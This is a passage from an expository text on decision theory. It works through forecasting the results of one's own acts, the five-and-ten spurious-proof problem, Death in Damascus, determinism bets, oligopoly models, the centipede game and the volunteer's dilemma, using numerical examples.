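Harm to individuals also depends on the joint distribution. In the earlier example of a doctor with 100 patients, half would recover with drug A, half with drug B, and a quarter with no treatment. A large trial could reveal these proportions, but not that drug B harmed 25 patients who would have recovered untreated while drug A harmed none, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Knowing how an act works can help. If the farmer checks that no water drains out through her barn doors,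 she can rule out the second column without observing the same night both with and without her action.

### Learning from the road taken

An agent that chooses repeatedly sees the results of what it does, but not of what it could have done instead. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model how this affects its beliefs. Their agent is unsure which causal model of the world is true and assigns probabilities to several. In each period it intervenes on some variables, observes others, and updates its probabilities. If it observes something that none of these models could produce, it adopts a different set of beliefs. In a steady state, the agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs, and the results never change those beliefs.

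In one example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe that the sun would not rise otherwise. They assign a value of 9 to a morning with the ritual and a sunrise, and 0 to a morning with neither. Each day they perform the ritual and the sun rises, as they expected. Their action forecast is correct, but their baseline forecast is wrong. They would have to skip the ritual to find out, so this steady state can last forever.

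The other example is a story about British rule in India. The governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the number of snakes, on a scale from 0 to 2, to stay at 1 without the bounty and fall to 0 with it. People start breeding cobras to collect the money, many escape, and the number rises to 2. The governor cannot explain this with his model, so he revises it and withdraws the bounty. He discovered the mistake in his action forecast because he acted.

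An agent is therefore more likely to correct some mistakes than others. If she is too optimistic about an option, she will tend to choose it and be disappointed. But if she is too pessimistic, as the tribe is about mornings without the ritual, she will tend to avoid the option and so never see that she was wrong.

An agent who doubts her model may try an action that looks worse in order to learn. Halpern and colleagues account for this by letting her value future choices as well as the present one, but the tribe is certain of its model and so sees nothing to learn. They therefore also describe an agent who suspects that she has overlooked something but doesn't know what. She assigns each action a probability of surprising her and gives a value to being surprised.

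Suppose the tribe counts each day as worth 0.9 times the day before. Performing the ritual forever, at 9 a day, is then worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. Suppose also that the tribe thinks skipping the ritual once has a one in ten chance of surprising them, and that they would go back to it for good if it didn't. Without a surprise, they would expect 0 that day and 0.9 × 90 = 81 from the days after it. Skipping is worthwhile only if 0.1 × v + 0.9 × 81 is greater than 90, where v is the value of being surprised. So v must be more than 171, nearly twice the value of performing the ritual forever, which means that people who are fairly satisfied with their routine have little reason to test it.

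Even ample experience on both branches doesn't guarantee that an agent will settle on one option. In a third example, an agent can choose left or right, and each in fact pays off half the time. She considers only two models. In one, right pays off 75 percent of the time and left 50 percent, and in the other these figures are reversed. While she chooses right, it pays off half the time, which gradually convinces her that left is better. After she switches to left, the same thing happens, so she switches back and forth forever. No single result can rule out both models, because each allows any run of wins and losses.

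A farmer who has laid sandbags before every storm for thirty years has a lot of evidence for her action forecast but none of her own for her baseline. She can get some by comparing her barn with her neighbours' unprotected barns in the same storm and at the same height above the river. She could also leave a cheap shed unprotected next to a sandbagged one. If both stay dry in storm after storm, she may be spending 500 dollars per storm to protect a barn that would not have flooded.

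## Predicting one's own choice while making it

A farmer who has laid sandbags before every storm for thirty years also has excellent evidence that she will lay them tonight. Her prediction that she will do so is about her own act, whereas her baseline forecast is about what would happen to the barn if she didn't. She can be 99 percent sure that she will lay the bags and still think the barn would have a 30 percent chance of flooding without them.

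If she blended the two, as her insurer does, the bags would look almost useless, so she has to keep any prediction of her own choice out of her baseline forecast. Some philosophers go further and hold that she cannot predict her choice at all while she is deciding.

### Betting on one's own decision

Wolfgang Spohn, in 1977, and later Isaac Levi argued that nobody can assign a probability to an act while deliberating about whether to perform it. Philosophers summarize this as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The thesis applies only to the choice at hand, so the farmer can still say how likely she is to stack bags next spring, or how likely her neighbour is to stack his tonight.

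Their main argument treats probabilities as betting rates, so thinking an event 60 percent likely means being willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Suppose a bookmaker sells the farmer tickets on her own decision. Stacking the bags is worth 1,500 dollars more to her than leaving the barn alone, so a one-dollar ticket on leaving it alone is worth nothing to her. She can make a one-dollar ticket on stacking pay out by stacking the bags, so she should buy it at any price below a dollar.

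If a larger ticket pays 2,000 dollars for leaving the barn alone, then leaving it alone has an expected value of −1,000. That is 500 better than −1,500, so she should pay up to 500 for the ticket, a quarter of the prize. If the ticket pays 6,000, she should pay up to 4,500, three quarters of the prize. Her prices depend on how much she can win, not on how likely she thought she was to leave the barn alone. Spohn and Levi concluded that she has no betting rate for her own act, and therefore no probability for it.

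James Joyce replied in 2002 that this is a poor way to measure belief. The ticket gives the farmer a new reason to leave the barn, so it changes the belief it was supposed to measure. The farmer could still have had a belief before the ticket was offered, just as a drop of water has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it.

Levi also thought such probabilities would be useless, because the farmer chooses by comparing the values of her options, and her probability of picking each one doesn't change either value. Joyce agreed that the farmer's beliefs about her own acts do not justify what she does, but he argued that they help cause it. To settle on stacking the bags, she has to believe that her decision will lead her to stack them, and that belief tends to make itself true.

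Wlodek Rabinowicz, also in 2002, distinguished a strong version of the thesis, on which a deliberator has no probabilities for her options, from a weak version, on which she is never certain which option she will take. The betting argument is meant to support the strong version, which Alan Hájek rejected in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The strong version also has an awkward consequence for the deliberator's other beliefs. If the farmer has no probability for stacking the bags, she has none for there being bags at the doors tonight, and she can say only that the chance of a flood is between 10 and 30 percent. Her thirty years of stacking bags should surely allow a more precise estimate.

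The weak version is more plausible, because someone who is already certain what she will do seems to have nothing left to decide. But this certainty often seems to cause people no trouble. Anyone offered either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill knows at once which she will take, and she still takes the ten because it is worth more.

### Five dollars or ten

A formal agent that does the same is surprisingly hard to write down. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why, using the example of an agent that cares only about money and can take either $5 or $10. The agent is a program that can reason about its own code, so it may be able to work out what it will do before acting.

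Evidential decision theorists use probabilities conditional on an act, which are undefined if the agent is certain it won't perform that act. If the agent is sure that it won't take the 5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the 5 is zero divided by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof avoids the division but can fall into a worse trap. The one that Demski and Garrabrant describe works as follows:

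1. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes 10, it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

A second program, representing the rest of the universe, pays the agent the amount it takes. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though one would expect the search to find nothing with x greater than y and the agent to take the 10.

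To see why, let S be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the 5, since 5 is greater than 0. It will then get 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and the "if" here is the weak one used by Dummett's fatalist, which makes a statement true whenever its "if" part is false. So if S has a proof, S is true.

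The agent has the code of both programs, so it can go through this reasoning itself and prove that a proof of S would make S true. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So the agent proves S and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof", although every step in it is valid. The agent does not take the 10, so "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true. For the same reason, "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10" and "if the agent takes 10, it gets a million" are also true. None of these statements shows what the agent would get by taking the 10. The agent needed a counterfactual for its action forecast, but it used a weak "if" statement that its own choice had made true. Further checking won't help, because it will only confirm that S is true.

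### Attempts at a repair

The agent above takes the 5 when it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default, but an agent without this default can run into the same trouble. Suppose the agent looks for any proof about what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better act. It takes the 10, because there is a very short proof that taking the 5 leads to 5 and taking the 10 leads to 10. According to a blog version of the argument published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, this works only while the universe is easy to predict. If a complicated program pays out the same sums, the genuine proof becomes long, while the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't have to work through that program.

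Another proposal is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do. It might know its code perfectly and still allow that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits. This defines the previously undefined probabilities, but they may be absurd. An agent that nearly always takes the left path might reason that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. That would be a bad reason for always going left, since the right path may be fine.

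The agent does better if it sometimes takes each act at random and learns from the results. Programmers call this ε-exploration. An agent that plays similar games often enough will learn that taking the 10 yields 10, provided it cannot predict when it will explore. But an act can have different results as a rare surprise than as a habit. In MIRI's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard meets an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might get away with stealing on a random impulse, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. If he concluded that stealing is profitable and made it a policy, the interviewer would notice and not hire him.

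Scott Garrabrant discussed another fix, the "chicken rule", in the comments under *Decision Theory*, posted by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018). If the agent proves that it will take a certain action, it takes a different one. A proof that it will take the 5 would make it take the 10, so a sound proof system can never contain such a proof. An agent with enough time then proves that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10. But the rule depends on the agent recognising the forbidden conclusion. A random proof search might miss "I take the 5" but find "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the loop could start again.

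The chicken rule is the most instructive of these repairs because it makes the weak thesis about deliberation precise. The agent may reason freely about its own code, but it must not be able to settle which act it will take before it has compared them. This secures sensible forecasts in the simple problem, but the rule has nothing to do with money, and an agent that proved it would take the 10 would have to take the 5.

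People manage without such a rule. Demski and Garrabrant's human chooser knows that she will take the 10. If she tries to imagine taking the 5, she may think something silly, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm because the 5 is the worse option, whereas the program is stuck because it makes its silly forecast about the better one.

### An appointment in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described a case in which, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, the payoffs effectively depend on what the agent expects to do. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) gives a version with numbers. You are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay 1 dollar to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at 1,000 dollars, and you will lose it if you and Death are in the same city. Death decided yesterday where to go by predicting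 your choice, and his predictions are never wrong. You know all this.

Your choice does not influence where Death goes, so a causal decision theorist treats his location as fixed. But what you expect to do is evidence about where he is. Suppose you think there is a 90 percent chance that you will stay. Then you should be 90 percent sure that Death will be in Damascus, and the causal values are:

Stay: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

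Flee: (0.9 × 1,000) − 1 = 899

Fleeing looks far better, so you start to pack. Once you are 90 percent sure that you will flee, you should be 90 percent sure that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying is now worth 900 and fleeing 99. Each provisional decision undermines the forecast that supported it. Soares and Levinstein conclude that, if causal decision theory is right, a rational agent here cannot be certain of her act before she decides, because if she were certain that she would stay, she would have to flee.

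Brian Skyrms proposed a model of deliberation for such cases in 1990. The agent works out the value of each option by her present lights, along with the average of these values, weighted by how likely she is to take each option. In the example, the average is 179.9 (0.9 × 100 plus 0.1 × 899). She then becomes a little more confident that she will take an option that is better than the average and a little less confident about one that is worse, revises her beliefs about Death accordingly, and calculates again. She stops when another round would change nothing. If p is her probability of staying, this happens when the two options have the same value:

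1,000 × (1 − p) = (1,000 × p) − 1

So p is 0.5005, and both options are worth 499.50.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do. Frank Arntzenius held that causal decision theory tells her only what to believe about her own act. Joyce held that she may choose either option. Soares and Levinstein have her toss a mental coin with a 50.05 percent chance of landing on "stay", partly because people who often face such problems should act in line with their own predictions. The coin looks random to her, but Death has foreseen how it will land, so she dies either way.

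At equilibrium, she is therefore certain that she will die, yet each of her two action forecasts gives her about an even chance of living. "I would have about an even chance if I fled" and "if I do flee, Death will be there" can both be true, because the first holds Death's location fixed and the second treats her flight as evidence of where he is. But the forecasts are of little help to her. An evidential decision theorist would stay, because she expects to die in either city and staying saves a dollar. Soares and Levinstein also favour staying. They argue that she should ask what would happen if her way of deciding had a different output, since Death's prediction would then have been different too.

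Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) describes the opposite kind of case, in which each choice looks better as you become more confident that you will make it. You live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left 10 dollars in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Suppose you are 75 percent sure that you will stay, because you always have. Staying then has an expected value of 7.50 dollars (0.75 × 10), and going has an expected value of 3.75 dollars (0.25 × 15). On Skyrms's model, you become increasingly confident that you will stay, and you end up with 10 dollars. If you had started out more than 40 percent confident that you would go, the same procedure would have taken you to Secaucus and 15 dollars.

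A habit of staying at home hardly seems a reason to accept the smaller prize. Fusco allows you to board the bus even though going looks worse at first, because by the time you arrive you will be confident that you did the right thing. Under her rule, an act is acceptable if it looks at least as good as the alternatives once you are nearly certain you will do it. Choosing either city passes this test in the New Jersey case, but neither choice passes it in the Death case.

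These cases count against Levi's claim that a deliberator has no use for probabilities about her own acts. When the state of the world depends on someone's prediction of the deliberator's choice, her own expectations about that choice are evidence about that state. The New Jersey case also shows that using these expectations is risky, because a person who treats her first guess about what she will do as fixed can reason her way into a choice that leaves her five dollars worse off.

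### A bet on yesterday

Death's prediction could be wrong in principle. But if determinism is true, yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together determine what you will do today. The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to causal decision theory. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the objection with these payoffs. Let P be the statement that yesterday's state and the actual laws together guarantee that you will keep your arm down.

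| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | 10 | −1 |
| Keep it down | 1 | −10 |

You are certain of determinism, so you know that P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. Keeping it down will win you a dollar and raising it will lose you one. The payoffs of 10 and −10 are impossible. Almost everybody agrees that you should keep your arm down.

The causal formula gives the opposite answer. You can't influence yesterday or the laws, so P has the same probability, p, on either option:

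Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Keep down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm comes out 9 dollars better whatever p is, just as taking both boxes comes out 1,000 dollars better in Newcomb's problem.

It is hard to interpret "if I raised my arm" when the past and the laws guarantee that you won't. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains that either the past or the laws would have to be different. David Lewis keeps the past the same until shortly before the act, then allows a small "miracle", a local break in the actual laws that lets your arm go up. Cian Dorr keeps the laws unbroken. On his account, history would have looked the same on a large scale, but its microscopic details would have differed all the way back.

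The choice between these accounts makes no difference for the farmer. Neither a tiny miracle in her brain nor a different arrangement of molecules last century would change the height of the river tonight, so her barn has the same baseline risk on both accounts. The accounts matter in Ahmed's bet because its prizes depend on the past and the laws themselves. Switching from Lewis's account to Dorr's solves the problem in that bet, but Kment constructs a similar bet where the causal formula gives the wrong answer on Dorr's account. His bet is on whether yesterday's actual state guarantees, under the laws, that you will keep your arm down.

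Adam Elga sharpened the objection with two problems, which Fusco reports. Suppose you are very confident that D, a deterministic theory of physics, is true. In the first problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false, so you should raise your hand. The second problem involves H, the statement that the universe began in one of the states that, according to D, lead to your raising your hand. You get a million dollars if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra thousand for keeping your hand down. This is a Newcomb problem, so a causal decision theorist will keep their hand down.

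Elga proved that no single set of forecasts supports both choices. Write P_up for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand and P_down for those on the supposition that you don't. If your hand goes up and D is true, H must be true, so P_up(H) is at least as great as P_up(D). If your hand stays down and H is true, D must be false, so P_down(H) is no greater than P_down(not D). The right choice in the first problem requires P_up(D) to be greater than P_down(not D). Together these give:

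P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D) < P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H)

For example, if P_up(D) is 95 percent and P_down(not D) is 5 percent, raising your hand makes H at least 90 percentage points more likely. In the second problem, that increase is worth at least $900,000, so you should raise your hand there too and give up the $1,000. A causal decision theorist can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting the right choice in the first problem.

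### What stays fixed in the untaken option

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the laws fixed by excluding any outcome that the agent knows would break them. In their example, Simone is 99 percent sure of a statement about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth 10,000 dollars if it is true and loses 10 dollars if it is false. But she also knows that the statement, if true, guarantees that she won't bet. The causal formula values the bet at about 9,900 dollars, even though the laws allow her only to lose 10 dollars by betting. Once the car outcome is excluded and the remaining probabilities are adjusted, the formula values the bet at −10 dollars, so she should refuse it. In Ahmed's case, the same procedure excludes the outcomes worth 10 and −10, so you should keep your arm down.

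In an ordinary Newcomb problem, Sandgren and Williamson still recommend taking both boxes. A determinist knows that one of her options would break the laws, but she doesn't know which, so she has no outcome to exclude. They leave open how sure she must be that an outcome would break a law before she excludes it. Suppose she is only 99 percent sure that winning Ahmed's 10 dollars would break a law. If the rule requires certainty, she can't exclude that outcome and should raise her arm, while a lower threshold would let her exclude it. Requiring certainty is hard to accept, because a one percent doubt would then lead her to pursue a prize she is nearly certain she cannot win.

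Kment keeps fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the whole past and all the laws. You then evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts, so the calculation involves no miracle or altered past. If raising your arm is compatible with the fixed facts, P is false and you lose a dollar. If keeping it down is compatible with them, P is true and you win a dollar.

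This answers Ahmed's bet neatly but creates considerable problems elsewhere. Kment shows that the rule amounts to evidential decision theory for an agent who is sure that her act is predetermined, causal decision theory for one who is sure that it isn't, and a weighted average of the two for anyone less certain. So a convinced determinist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Even a small probability of determinism can be enough to favour one box. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and you give determinism a probability of just 1 percent. Kment's formula then favours one box by about 3,900 dollars, so hardly anybody could be sure enough that determinism is false to justify taking both.

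Fusco treats the prediction, or whatever facts it rests on, as independent of your act, as causal decision theorists always have, but lets your expectations about your own act change. Elga assumed that you have the same probabilities in both of his problems. Fusco accepts that you start with the same ones, but argues that the prizes change what you expect to do. In the first problem you become confident that you will raise your hand, and so that H is true. In the second you become confident that you won't raise it. Your probabilities therefore differ by the time you act, so Elga's proof does not apply.

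Fusco answers the possible objection that you might face both problems at once by saying that this would be a third problem, with the prizes added together. A prize of 100 dollars for betting correctly on D can't make up for the thousand that you get by keeping your hand down. If the prize is 2,000, raising your hand may be the better choice, and causal decision theory allows that. Her argument also doesn't require her to say whether the past or the laws would have been different. But shifting expectations don't help with Ahmed's bet if P counts as independent of what you do, because 11p − 1 is greater than 11p − 10 for every value of p.

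Howard Sobel and Joyce replied, more radically, that a bet like Ahmed's is not a real decision. Joyce argues that once you describe the possible states so finely that each allows only one act, you can find out what you will do but no longer choose it. Sandgren and Williamson object that people in such cases can still use advice. In their example, Barbara is practically certain that a bet would cost her 100 dollars, while Ian is practically certain that it would win him 200. Even if the past has settled what each of them will do, it would be odd not to advise them differently.

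### What has to be open

If determinism is true, then in one sense people can do only what they actually do. Schwarz argues that this sense of "can" is irrelevant to decision theory, because programmers apply the theory to artificial agents whose behaviour they can predict from the design and the inputs. He calls a decision available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead her to make it, and holds that she can do whatever an available decision would bring about. The farmer can leave her barn alone in this sense, since she would do so if she thought the bags were useless or cared less about the hay. She cannot fly, because no decision would get her off the ground, so her options must not include flying, however well it would score.

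Some change in a person's state of mind would make her believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she can't make herself believe it by deciding to. Schwarz therefore counts only what happens through a decision.

On this account, an option can be open to an agent who is almost certain she won't take it. The farmer's 99 percent is a forecast of how her deliberation will end, and it depends on her having reasons to stack the bags. Her reasoning would be circular if she used the forecast as one of those reasons. The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes this mistake when it rejects the 10 because of a statement that is true only because it rejects the 10.

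To treat her choice as open, the farmer has to assume that she would do whichever thing she decided to do, and that her decision depends on how her two forecasts compare. She can assume this even if she is completely certain what she will do, as long as she bases her forecast for the other option on what she knows about rivers and barns. Such certainty is a bigger problem for an evidential decision theorist, because probabilities conditional on an option are undefined when that option has probability zero. If the weather office tells the farmer tonight that the risk without bags is only 3 percent, she has to be able to leave them in the shed, even though she has stacked them before every storm for thirty years.

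## How other agents enter both forecasts

The farmer's neighbour may put his own sandbags at her barn if he sees that she has left it unprotected. Let q be the probability that he would. If she does nothing, the chance of a flood, in percent, is:

10q + 30(1 − q) = 30 − 20q

A flood costs 10,000 dollars, so her average loss is 3,000 − 2,000q dollars if she does nothing and 1,500 dollars, whatever q is, if she lays her own bags. She therefore does better to lay the bags if q is below 0.75 and to do nothing if it is above. Von Wright's baseline, which leaves out every agent, amounts to setting q at zero.

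### "Someone else will do it"

People often excuse themselves from a task by saying that someone else will do it. The EA Forum calls this consideration replaceability. It gives the farmer a good reason to stay indoors if q is 0.8. But if q is 0.5 and she stays indoors, her barn has a 20 percent chance of flooding and she loses 2,000 on average, which is 500 more than if she had acted.

She has little evidence about q, the chance that her neighbour would come if she did nothing, because she has protected her barn before every storm for thirty years. He has never laid a bag there, but he has never needed to, so she would learn more by asking him than from his past behaviour.

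How well he would do the job also matters. Suppose his bags are old and would cut the risk only to 20 percent. If she does nothing, the risk is then 30 − 10q percent. Even if he were certain to come, she would lose 2,000 on average, so she should lay her own bags whatever q is.

The neighbour's bags cost him 500 dollars, just as hers cost her, so her gain from leaving the job to him comes entirely from money he spends. If she cares about his money as much as her own, the average loss from doing nothing is 3,000 − 1,500q, which is more than 1,500 unless he is certain to come.

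People use the same excuse for harmful acts. A man offered money to cut a levee may say that if he refuses, somebody else will do it. Often this isn't true, because the next man may refuse as well. If it is true, his refusal won't prevent the flood, but he may still be to blame for it if he accepts, as the second gunman is to blame for a death he could not have prevented.

If the farmer has time to lay her bags after dusk, she can wait and see whether her neighbour comes. She then loses 1,000 on average if he does and 1,500 if he doesn't, or 1,500 − 500q overall. Waiting is better than laying the bags at once for any q above zero, and better than relying on him unless he is certain to come. The plan fails if he is also waiting to see whether she will do it.

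### A rival who adjusts

The neighbour affects the farmer's baseline forecast. Other people's responses can affect an action forecast just as much, as in a market with two firms. Suppose they sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If one firm produces x and its rival produces y, the firm's profit is:

x × (120 − x − y)

Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed such markets in 1838 on the assumption that each firm takes the other's output as fixed. With y fixed, a small increase in x changes the profit at a rate of 120 − 2x − y. Profit is highest where this rate is zero, so the firm's best output is:

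x = 60 − y/2

The same rule applies to the rival. If both firms follow it, they produce the same amount, so x = 60 − x/2, which gives x = 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

Heinrich von Stackelberg considered in 1934 what happens if one firm chooses first and knows that its rival will see its output and adjust. The leader replaces y in the profit formula with the rival's best response, 60 − x/2. The price becomes 60 − x/2, and the leader's profit is:

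x × (60 − x/2) = 60x − x²/2

This is highest when x is 60. The rival then produces 30, the price is 30, and the leader earns 1,800.

A firm that is considering an increase from 40 to 60 will therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how it expects its rival to respond. If the rival stays at 40, the price falls to 20 and the firm's profit falls to 1,200. If the rival cuts its output to 30, the firm's profit rises to 1,800. The firm does badly if it expects an adjustment that doesn't come:

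| | Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the other's output as fixed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| The firm leads and the rival adjusts | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| The firm expects an adjustment, but the rival stays at 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Each expects the other to adjust | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival must see the leader's output before choosing its own, and believe the leader will stick to it. Once the rival has settled on 30, the leader could earn more by cutting back to 45, since 45 × 45 is 2,025. A rival that expected this would not have cut its output to 30. Stackelberg's forecast is therefore safest for a firm that can't easily change its output, perhaps because it has already signed contracts to deliver 60.

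### What Bob would think if Ann went on

In a game with several moves, a player's choice can depend on what another player would conclude from a move she is not going to make. The standard example is Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, which Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, examines in versions of different lengths. In the three-move version, Ann can stop the game or let it go on. If she lets it go on, Bob has the same choice, and if he lets it go on too, Ann chooses once more:

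| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Ann, at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody | 3 | 6 |

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting at the last move and working back. At the third move Ann would stop, because 4 is more than 3. Bob would therefore get 3 by going on at the second move, so he would stop and take 4. Ann would therefore get 1 by going on at the first move, so she stops and takes 2. Both would have done better if neither had stopped.

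Ann's decision depends on her forecast of what Bob would do if she went on. But Bob would then have seen her do something that, according to the argument, a rational player would never do. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that he might therefore doubt that she is rational, or doubt that she believes he is. Suppose he thinks she would go on again at the third move with probability r. He gets 4 by stopping and an average of 6r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + 3r by going on, so he goes on if r is more than one third.

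This gives Ann a reason to go on. If Bob takes her first move as a sign that she is irrational, he may continue, and she can then stop at the third move and get 4. If c is the probability that he would continue, going on is worth 4c + (1 − c) = 1 + 3c to her, which is more than 2 if c is above one third. But a shrewd Bob will realise that a rational Ann could have gone on for this very reason, so he has less reason to expect her to go on again.

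The argument for stopping assumes that both players are rational, that each knows the other is, and that Ann knows that Bob knows she is. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny objected that this reasoning breaks down if Bob also knows what Ann knows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains. Bob can then work out that Ann will stop. If she goes on, something he thought he knew was false, and the assumptions don't determine which belief he should give up.

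Aumann thought the objection was unsound and offered a proof that avoids it. He assumed only that the players start with common knowledge that they will choose rationally at every move they actually reach. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If play could reach the third move, Ann would stop there. Bob would know this, so he should already have stopped at the second. But if the second move is the last that play could reach, Ann knows that Bob will stop there, so she should have stopped at the first.

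This shows that an observer who knows all this about the players can predict that Ann will stop, but it does not show that she has a good reason to. On Aumann's main definition, a player chooses rationally unless she knows of another choice that would get her more. Ann could therefore stop rationally without any idea of what Bob would have done. The economist Ken Binmore makes a similar complaint about an earlier proof by Aumann. He argues that we cannot say whether a player's move is rational if we can say nothing about what would happen after a different move. Aumann adds that his theorem still holds if players maximise expected utility. In that version Ann needs an action forecast for going on, and she stops rationally only if she thinks the probability that Bob would continue is at most one third.

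### Two opposite theorems

Aumann had earlier proved that common knowledge of a stronger condition, "substantive rationality", leads to the backward-induction outcome. A player is substantively rational if, at every move she might have to make, she would choose rationally if she got there. Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality need not lead to that outcome. Halpern (2000), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, showed that both were right, because they interpreted "if she got there" differently.

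Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explain the difference with another three-move game. Ann and Bob each get 2 if Ann stops at the first move, 1 if Bob stops at the second, 0 if Ann stops at the third, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody should stop.

But suppose Ann stops at once, and Bob would have stopped at the second move if she hadn't. Bob knows at the start that Ann would go on at the third move. Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob knows at the start, so the plan is irrational because it gives up 3 for 1. Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if Ann had surprised him by going on. Bob might then worry that she would stop at the third move and leave them with nothing. If he thought this more than two thirds likely, he would be right to stop and take 1. Ann knows that he would stop, so she is right to take 2 at once.

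Halpern reconciled the theorems by adding a condition. Roughly, a surprising move must not give a player new doubts about the rest of the game. Under that condition, Stalnaker's kind of rationality also leads to backward induction.

Stalnaker's reading suits a decision better, because Bob would choose with the beliefs he had at the time. Ann's action forecast should therefore include what Bob would come to believe. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker writes that a deliberating agent must consider what others might believe about the effects of her choices. It would be strange for Bob to distrust Ann because she made the move that leads to the best result for both, but the definition of rationality doesn't rule it out, so Ann has to know Bob well enough to judge whether he would.

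### Waiting for a volunteer

Suppose the farmer and her neighbour share a barn, and each would lose 10,000 dollars in a flood. One set of sandbags is enough to protect it, which saves each of them 2,000 dollars on average and costs whoever lays the bags 500. They have to decide at the same time, without talking. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of problem in 1985 and named it the volunteer's dilemma.

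In general there are n players. If at least one of them volunteers, everybody gets a benefit B, and each volunteer pays a cost K. Let s be the probability that any given player stays out. A volunteer gets B − K for certain. A player who stays out gets B unless all the other n − 1 players stay out too, so her expected gain is B × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹). If volunteering were better, everybody would volunteer, and then staying out would be better. If staying out were better, nobody would volunteer, and then volunteering would be better. The two must therefore be equally good:

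B − K = B × (1 − sⁿ⁻¹)

sⁿ⁻¹ = K/B

s = (K/B)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody volunteers is sⁿ, or (K/B)^(n/(n−1)). This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Let George Do It* notes that it is the only one in which all players follow the same strategy. For the shared barn, K/B is a quarter:

| Number of players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
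|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 24.7% |

With two players, each volunteers with a probability of 0.75, the same figure at which the farmer was indifferent about laying the bags herself. As the group grows, the chance that nobody volunteers approaches K/B, or 25 percent. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same result to people leaving a room where somebody lies injured. As the number of passers-by grows, each is less likely to help, and the chance that at least one person helps approaches a fixed level.

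Members of a large group gain nothing from its size at this equilibrium. Each expects B − K, the same as if she always volunteered, although the group needs only one volunteer. They would do better with a rota. If everybody knows it is the farmer's turn, she lays the bags because she expects nobody else to come, and the others stay at home because they expect her to do it. This is also a Nash equilibrium, and the barn is always protected.

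Experiments support only part of the theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments find people volunteer less in larger groups, but typically do not find that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once, in groups of between 3 and about 100. Volunteering did not fall steadily as the groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering discouraged people only in the smallest groups.

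A player who used the equilibrium as her forecast might therefore underestimate how likely other people are to volunteer. Suppose groups of ten in fact fail only 6.25 percent of the time, as two players would at equilibrium. If everybody is equally likely to volunteer, the chance that at least one of the other nine volunteers is about 92 percent. That is well above 75 percent, so a player who cares only about her own gain should stay at home. The forecast also assumes that the other players haven't all read the same research.

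### One vote among a hundred and one

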